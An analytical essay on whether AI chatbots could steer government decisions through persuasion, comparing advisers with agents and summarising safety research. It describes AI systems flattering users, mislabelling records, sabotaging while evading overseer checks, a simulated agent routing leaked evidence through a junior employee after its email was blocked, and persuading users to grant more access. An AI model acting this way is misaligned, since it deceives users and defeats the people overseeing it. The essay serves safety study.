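In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations between five models and users who wanted information or advice. Without being instructed to persuade, the models used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of human replies to similar questions on Reddit.

The list of 40 persuasion techniques included logical argument and encouragement, so almost any helpful answer would count as using one. It is more informative that the techniques varied with the subject but hardly at all with how the simulated users responded. Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% overall. The models therefore have a fairly consistent style of persuasion within a subject, but this does not show that they push people in a consistent direction. A model could argue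 logically for laboratories with one person and for stockpiles with another.

Their preferences seem less stable. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered the same subjective questions five times each. They gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions, although both were highly consistent in mathematics. The subjective task was to predict which emoji belonged in a tweet, so the result may not apply to preferences about public health policy.

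A model can also give inconsistent answers and still favor one option overall. Suppose it recommends stockpiles 55% of the time and laboratories 45%. If someone asked it five times, there would be a 93% chance of getting conflicting answers. Across a million conversations, it would still recommend stockpiles about 100,000 more times than laboratories.

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values that models express in short answers and in long ones. A quick questionnaire is therefore a poor test of how a model will lean in a two-page briefing. The paper also finds that models' value preferences affect features of the arguments they write, so a briefing could give the official a balanced conclusion and still argue more persuasively for one side.

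A model's behaviour can also change as a conversation gets longer. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Anthropic research suggesting that models can become more harmful after repeated prompts that push them towards self-reflection or emotional subjects. If so, two identical copies of a model may behave differently after an hour with different users.

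The experiments on political ideology and feminism suggest different conclusions, and neither shows whether a model influences people towards the same end on many subjects, as it would if its conversations shared a goal.

*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) compares two ways of giving a model personality traits. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran did not reliably make it try to persuade people unprompted, but further training on examples did. Even training on persuasion about harmless subjects made a model more likely to try to persuade people about controversial and harmful ones. A chatbot trained to sell shoes might therefore also try harder to change people's minds about vaccines. But these results concern how readily a model tries to persuade people, and don't show that its attempts share a single goal.

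Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe high-stakes simulations in which AI models, without being told to, mislabelled transcripts to influence later events. In other cases, models coached whistleblowers, covertly changed code or helped users commit fraud. These failures are serious, but they are too varied to suggest that the models were all pursuing the same goal.

### What Anthropic found when it looked for goals

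In its April assessment, Anthropic distinguishes two forms of misalignment. A coherently misaligned model acts as one broadly consistent agent, and misaligned processing influences most of what it does. A model with context-dependent misalignment is more like a group of characters that different situations bring out, and at least one of those characters is misaligned. Anthropic treats these as ends of a spectrum. Its rough measure of coherence is the fraction of possible inputs that would trigger misaligned processing.

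A coherent model can still look harmless most of the time. It might check every conversation for an opportunity to advance its goal, usually find none, and give an honest answer. It would be misaligned in all those conversations even though nobody could fault its advice.

Anthropic gives several reasons to expect coherence to make a misaligned model more dangerous. A coherent model is more likely to be misaligned when its best opportunity arises. It can take many small steps that add up, and perhaps coordinate them across contexts. It is also more likely to have shown its misalignment during training, so a model that is still misaligned afterward may have learned to hide it. Finally, models that misbehave only rarely can help supervise one another, provided they don't fail at the same time. Models' errors are correlated, which is a reason to doubt that condition.

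Coherent misalignment should also be easier to find, because it shows up in more situations. A model that favoured the vaccine maker only when someone mentioned a budget vote would behave well in nearly every test, so it could pass those tests without hiding anything.

The argument for counting conversation as high-stakes may require only this narrower kind of misalignment, since a dangerous system has to be consistent only where it has leverage. Anthropic thinks a narrow trigger will rarely coincide with a good opportunity. Suppose 100 of a million conversations matter. If an unrelated quirk of wording triggers misbehaviour in one conversation in 10,000, there is about a 1% chance that it affects any of those 100. But if the trigger is a sign that the user has power, it could affect all of them.

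The August edition of Anthropic's risk report partly addresses this problem. By thezvi's paraphrase, its definitions now separate whether misbehaviour serves a goal from how wide a range of inputs triggers it. This allows for a goal that is coherent but rarely active, such as favouring the vaccine maker only before a budget vote.

Anthropic has found no dangerous coherent goal in its models. In February, it attributed most of the failures it saw in Claude Opus 4.6 to the model trying too hard to complete tasks, sometimes by taking risky steps without permission. It considered its case against context-dependent misalignment somewhat weaker, because no test can cover every situation. According to thezvi, Anthropic said in August that unknown misalignment across a wide range of inputs was very unlikely and, with less confidence, that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment was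 low. He agrees that this harm is probably low, but thinks the supporting arguments amount to little more than experience so far.

Attempts to create misaligned models on purpose offer some reassurance. One model Anthropic trained for research misbehaved in some settings but not others, which looked more like a general tendency to behave badly than the pursuit of a single aim. In other work, researchers needed heavy-handed training to give a model a coherent hidden objective, and then further training to stop it from readily confessing. A small accident in training therefore seems unlikely to produce a coherent, secret goal. But these experiments used older and weaker models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this limits how much they show about Mythos Preview.

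The assessments are also less informative about chat than about agents. Mythos Preview was available only to selected customers, so the April assessment did not cover risks from outside use.

### Harm without a goal

Even if no model has a coherent goal, conversation can do harm. *Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. They first rated the potential for each kind of harm, then looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user acting on a delusion or regretting a message Claude had drafted.

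| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

The last column also covers conversations with moderate potential, so its figure for actions is slightly higher than the one for severe potential. The researchers consider these figures a lower bound, because people may regret something later without telling the chatbot, or never realise that anything went wrong. At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

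Claude most often distorted beliefs by flattering users and agreeing with them, and rarely by making things up. Some users suggested that people were watching or persecuting them, Claude emphatically agreed, and the users built larger theories on that agreement. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the harm came from people voluntarily giving up their judgement and Claude going along with it, not from Claude pushing them in a particular direction.

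Training could reinforce this behaviour without giving the model any aim of its own. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them more positively than other conversations. Their ratings fell below average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, but stayed high when they had acted on false beliefs. A preference model, which scores possible answers during training, sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score, although it was meant to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. A developer that trained a chatbot on such scores could make it more disempowering while customer satisfaction improved.

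These rates are rough estimates. Claude did the rating, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. When a problem appears in one conversation in a thousand, even a few false alarms can change the rate considerably. Among conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but it is unclear whether Claude, its users or their willingness to give feedback had changed.

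Most of the harm also had little to do with government. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with about 3% of those on law and government. Signs of actual harm appeared in less than about 0.1% of the law and government conversations. Presumably, many more of the people in that category had a visa or tenancy problem than wrote laws.

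Flattery has different effects from a uniform lean. A chatbot that agrees with everyone encourages one official's enthusiasm for laboratories and another's suspicion of them. The two influences cancel out in the national average, but both officials may decide badly. The most dangerous case would be a chatbot that praised a single leader's foolish plan. However, the experiment on 30 kinds of choice showed that flattery doesn't always harden people's views.

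Repeated feedback can produce something that resembles a goal. The dissertation *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* shows that feedback loops between an agent and its surroundings can lead the agent to optimise for something harmful even when nothing in its training explicitly rewards that. A person could create a similar loop in chat. If the official rejects four drafts because they sound too cautious, the model may make the fifth more confident than the evidence allows, even though its only aim was to write a draft she would accept.

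### What a goal would add

A model with a goal could concentrate its influence on people making important decisions. Suppose again that 100 of a million conversations concern such decisions. Shifting the probability of every decision by 0.01 would change one of the important ones on average, along with nearly 10,000 others. Shifting only the 100 important ones, by 0.3 each, would change 30 on average. The average shift across all the conversations would then be only 0.00003, which would hide the effect on those 100.

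To pursue one goal across separate conversations, the model would have to recognise important listeners and influence them strongly without arousing suspicion. Kalla's experiment suggests that covert influence is difficult when people haven't asked about the subject. It is easier when an official asks for a recommendation, and she may also reveal who she is.

A goal would also persist after a failure. If the health official rejected a stockpile in the spring, a model that overrated stockpiles would repeat its mistake only when she asked about them again. A model that favoured the manufacturer could use her summer question about hospital staffing to suggest a vaccination programme. It wouldn't need to remember the spring conversation, because its goal would lead it to look for ways to help the manufacturer in each conversation.

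Developers limit this persistence when they replace their models. Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April. A year-long plan would probably span several replacements, and a new model might not share the old one's goal. A shared mistake could last longer than a goal if each new model learned it from the same public texts.

A goal would make the most difference when a developer tries to correct the model. Once a developer discovers that a model misreads the evidence on laboratories, it can fix the problem for every ministry at once. Anthropic says that flattery has declined over successive generations of its models, though it hasn't disappeared. Unlike a model that is merely mistaken, a model with a goal might respond to correction by changing its method, so that it stopped overrating stockpiles but started recommending tender rules that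 helped the same manufacturer.

Developers could look for this difference by correcting one slanted answer and then checking whether the model's advice on related subjects had shifted in a way that served the same end. One new slant would be weak evidence, because retraining often has side effects. If several corrections in a row each produced a different slant in favour of the same company, an innocent mistake would be a much less likely explanation.

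## How influence through people differs from direct action

In a chat-only deployment, a slanted recommendation changes nothing until a person acts on it, whether the slant comes from a goal or a quirk. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5 gave the entire £97 prize to the charity in all 20 trials when asked to divide the money itself. When it advised participants and suggested an amount, its average suggestion was £36.70, and the people who had talked to it chose to donate £25.80 on average. If the model had controlled the money, the charity's share would have been nearly four times as large.

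Much of that gap arose before anyone rejected any advice, because the model adapted its suggestions to the person it was talking to. A chatbot trying to raise donations might have asked for more, but it would then have had to persuade people to give up money they wanted to keep. A system with access to their accounts could have transferred the money without persuading them.

### An adviser and an agent with the same aim

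Suppose an AI system favours vaccine research, and the health ministry is about to award £10 million of research money to outbreak laboratories. As an adviser, the system can only talk to the ministry's staff, so it would have to persuade them to move the money to vaccine research. If it were instead an agent able to edit the grant records and release payments, it could move the money itself.

| | Adviser | Agent |
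|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks, because memos wait for meetings | Minutes |
| Steps | People take all of them | Software takes all of them |
| Consent | Someone must agree at each step | Someone agrees once, by granting access |
| Feedback | Little, unless a user comes back and reports | Immediate: the payment goes through or fails |
| Visibility | Colleagues see the decision but not the chat | A log can show every change |
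| Reversibility | The ministry can reconsider until it pays, but people defend their decisions | The ministry can cut off access at once, but may not recover the money |
| Responsibility | The official who signed | Unclear: the ministry, the developer or whoever granted access |
| Scale | Any organisation whose staff ask for advice | Only systems it can reach |

The adviser's influence works slowly, which protects the ministry because a laboratory director who hears about the plan has time to complain. This protection is weaker when people must decide quickly, as a central banker must when a bank is failing.

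An agent also depends on people wherever it lacks access. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a test in July 2026 in which an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The agent did this by itself, but it needed a person to accept the code, and vigilant people stopped the attempt.

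An official who has to sign a spending decision has a good reason to check a chatbot's advice. But if the decision turns out badly, investigators will probably question her judgement without asking which chatbot she consulted, so the chatbot may go on giving the same advice to other ministries. If an AI agent had moved the money itself, investigators would look at the agent.

Access is also easier to withdraw than advice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of ways to control what agents may do, finds that most commercial agents let users edit or revoke permissions they have given, although few of the systems in the research literature do. A ministry can't revoke an argument that has already convinced its staff, who may keep acting on it until they forget it or hear a better one.

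An AI adviser's main advantage is scale, but it may need that scale if steering a government takes as many slanted answers as Anthropic (2025) expected. The more often a model has to misbehave in unrelated settings, the more Anthropic would expect a consistent goal to be behind the misbehavior, so a model without such a goal is less likely to succeed as an adviser.

### Five steps and thirty attempts

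To move the £10 million by advice alone, the system needs an analyst to recommend vaccine research, his manager to approve the memo, a committee to adopt it, the treasury to accept it and a finance officer to change the grant. Suppose each of them agrees 60% of the time, and each of the agent's five steps works 95% of the time. The chances of completing all five are

through people: 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

through software: 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

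These percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much attention people pay. If the analyst agrees 60% of the time and each of the other four approves 90% of what reaches them, the chance rises from 8% to 39%. The skewed summary of the laboratory evaluations could easily reach the budget this way, because nobody had to agree to anything that looked unusual. The agent's advantage also depends on its steps staying automated. If the ministry replaces one of them with a person who agrees 60% of the time, the agent's chance falls from 77% to 49%.

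A chatbot can make up for poor odds by advising many organisations. In thirty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success through people is

1 − (1 − 0.078)³⁰ ≈ 91%

But attempts are rarely independent. Suppose officials everywhere are more open to vaccine research after a bad flu season, which happens one year in five. If an attempt works 30% of the time in those years and 2.2% of the time in other years, the average is still about 8%, but the chance of at least one success in thirty attempts within the same year falls to about 59%. If every attempt had the same outcome, for instance because all thirty ministries followed one expert's verdict, thirty attempts would be no more likely to produce a success than one.

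People may also report failures. According to Anthropic, a handful of clearly detected sabotage attempts could lead it to remove a model from important deployments, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. Suppose, more strictly, that a single report ends the whole effort. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, r the chance that someone reports a failure and n the number of attempts, the chance of a success before the first report is

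p × (1 − qⁿ) ÷ (1 − q), where q = (1 − p) × (1 − r)

For thirty attempts that are otherwise independent, this gives:

| How many failures people report | Chance of a success through people | Chance of a success through software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | Almost 100% |
| One in 100 | 84% | Almost 100% |
| One in ten | 46% | 97% |
| Half | 14% | 87% |
| All | 8% | 77% |

Reporting therefore does far more to stop the adviser, which would typically fail about a dozen times before its first success. But failed advice seldom looks like an attack. An official who prefers laboratories will ignore the recommendation and think no more about it, whereas a blocked payment may set off an alarm. So the adviser could belong near the top of the table and the agent near the bottom, which would make them about equally likely to succeed.

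Failed attempts can help the ministry even if nobody reports them. Levy and colleagues point out that a specious argument may make a person more attentive and less trusting of the AI. If one failed attempt lowered each person's chance of agreeing from 60% to 50%, the next attempt through the same five people would succeed only 3% of the time.

A model without memory can't count its failures, so it would also have to judge how often to try. Anthropic tested a version of this skill with a game in which a model decided whether to plant a flaw in each of many separate rounds. The model won if it planted at least one flaw and none in the 10% of rounds that overseers checked. Planting flaws at the best possible rate would win about 70% of games. Claude Opus 4, deciding without written reasoning, won 7% of the 100-round games and none of the longer ones. Newer models may be better at this, but ministries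 don't announce how often they check, which would make the right rate harder to judge.

The five-step chain also leaves out how the conversation begins. In Levy and colleagues' model, the person and the AI must discuss the subject and the AI must try to persuade before the person can agree to anything. In one of their five scenarios, which is close to the grant example, an AI persuades a research director to give up on a promising safety programme. Levy and colleagues asked eight experts to rank the scenarios by risk, and none ranked this one highest. The rankings otherwise varied so much that almost every scenario received every rank. Experts who gave low estimates pointed to obstacles such as coordinating many copies of a model over a long time.

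### When people act for a chatbot

An engineer who runs a chatbot's code without reading it still counts as the person in a chat-only deployment, but he barely checks anything. If he approves 99% of what the chatbot writes, it will get five approvals in a row 95% of the time, compared with the agent's 77%. But an agent that must ask before every action depends on consent almost as much as an adviser does. Anthropic's coding agent asks users by default to approve unfamiliar commands, but in 2025 the company said it didn't apply such precautions consistently enough to rely on them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* finds that commercial agents tend to offer letting AI guardrails decide as the only alternative to constant requests. People who tire of the requests may approve them without reading, which would leave almost no difference between an adviser and an agent.

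#### An agent that ran out of options

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent turned to a person after it could no longer act directly. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant to a fictional team at Anthropic, and found evidence that the company was about to exaggerate the safety of a new model. Atlas raised this with colleagues and then with the company's leaders, who told it they were confident in the result. After the launch, Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

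Atlas then gave the evidence to Jenny, a hesitant junior researcher, and told her that other laboratories were praising the claim. It also warned her about the risk to her job and said it wouldn't ask her to be a whistleblower. When she asked for help with the wording, it drafted an innocent-looking question, and she posted it in a channel where Atlas couldn't post.

Another AI played Jenny, so the simulation shows what a model might try but not how a real employee would respond. It also shows that an agent keeps whatever influence it has over people when its tools are taken away. Lynch and colleagues could count how often models leaked information themselves, but they had no reliable automatic way to score the coaching, because each message was reasonable on its own.

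#### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The largest documented case of people acting on a model's behalf didn't require such a plan. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users objected. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, although the protests were at their height. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the protest campaign's hashtag on X between August and March.

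About 23,000 of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes to it. Of these, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Some gave two reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who felt grief and betrayal and treated the change as an ethical matter rather than a product update.

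None of these reasons depends on GPT-4o having wanted anything. Viewers also campaign to save cancelled television programmes. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. A developer could create this problem just by training a model to be pleasant company.

Wu's data cover what people wrote in public, not what GPT-4o told them in private, so we can't rule out that it encouraged some of the protests. Either way, the protests affected OpenAI. The model stayed available for about six months after OpenAI first tried to remove it, and replacing models is one of the ways developers limit how long a misaligned goal can last.

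#### Users who spread messages for personas

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay from September 2025, gives more suggestive evidence of a goal. It draws on a search through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and describes users who said they had "awakened" a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. They posted manifestos that the chatbot's persona had written, campaigned for AI rights, and shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some hoped their posts would enter the training data of future models. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* says about 30% of cases led to a project of this kind. That figure describes people who already had such a persona, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is among chatbot users.

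The posts are well documented, but the author found only a few transcripts of the conversations behind them. In many of those, the user had begun with someone else's seed, so the idea didn't come from the chatbot. The best evidence of something more deliberate is that the AI itself often seemed to suggest moving a persona to another company's model. Even so, the author thinks the behaviour mostly emerged without any human or AI intending it.

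A chain letter has no desires, but the versions that persuade people to copy them survive. Similarly, *persona parasitology* separates what a persona intends from how well the pattern spreads. A persona that sincerely wanted peaceful coexistence could still be part of a pattern that spreads aggressively and harms its users.

One reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* thought it neglected the users' own motives. The reader argued that if users believed a conscious being needed their help, they were spreading its messages out of misguided altruism. The author agreed that altruism and curiosity played a part, but added that the chatbots had also given many users an inflated sense of their own importance. Both explanations account for the posts without assuming that the chatbots had a goal that persisted across conversations.

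Private conversations would be a better test of whether a chatbot recruits people for a purpose of its own. Such a goal would be a more plausible explanation if a model regularly brought up its own retirement with users who hadn't mentioned it, but didn't do the same with the retirement of other models. Without that evidence, these cases show only that people will sometimes work hard for a chatbot.

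### Talking its way to more access

A chatbot could also become an agent by persuading someone to give it access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that highly capable systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. Levy and colleagues also list choices about permissions among the decisions that persuasion could compromise.

This could be easier than persuading people about each grant. Suppose the official complains that awarding research money takes six weeks, and the chatbot recommends letting an AI agent manage the grant records and payments. She and the ministry's security team must both agree, and the agent then takes the five automated steps:

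0.6 × 0.6 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 28%

That is more than three times the 8% chance of moving the money by advice alone. The agent would also keep its access for next year's grants, when its chance would be 77%.

Models might recommend more AI without having any goal. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models 100 questions about investments, studies, careers and start-ups, requesting the top five recommendations for each. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first. Those recommendations could be good advice, since AI has been growing quickly. But when they gave a job an AI-related title and kept the other details the same, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10%, well above the 2.7% difference in official pay records for the matched jobs.

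The study didn't cover permissions, so it can't show that a model would recommend giving itself access. It does suggest that if an official asks a chatbot how to speed up her grants office, the chatbot may recommend AI whether or not it would help. The agent she then installs might have no preference about vaccines, especially if it runs on another company's model, but it's more likely to share the chatbot's preference if both run on the same model.

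How much of a harm to attribute to a conversation depends on what would have happened without it. If the chatbot persuades the official to drop the laboratories and people later die in an outbreak that the laboratories would have caught, the conversation is a cause in its own right, because no other AI system was involved. If she installs an agent and the agent diverts the money, the conversation is only a contributing cause, and a minor one if the ministry was going to install an agent anyway. Organisations have many other reasons to adopt agents.

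A substantial contribution can be enough to make a conversation a high-stakes context. But this route is easier to guard than most influence through advice, because it leads to a decision that someone can identify in advance. *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends giving a system only the permissions its task requires and weighing what more permissions would let it do against the loss of oversight. The ministry could let the agent prepare grants but leave payments to the finance officer. It could also ask someone other than the chatbot whether it needs an agent at all.
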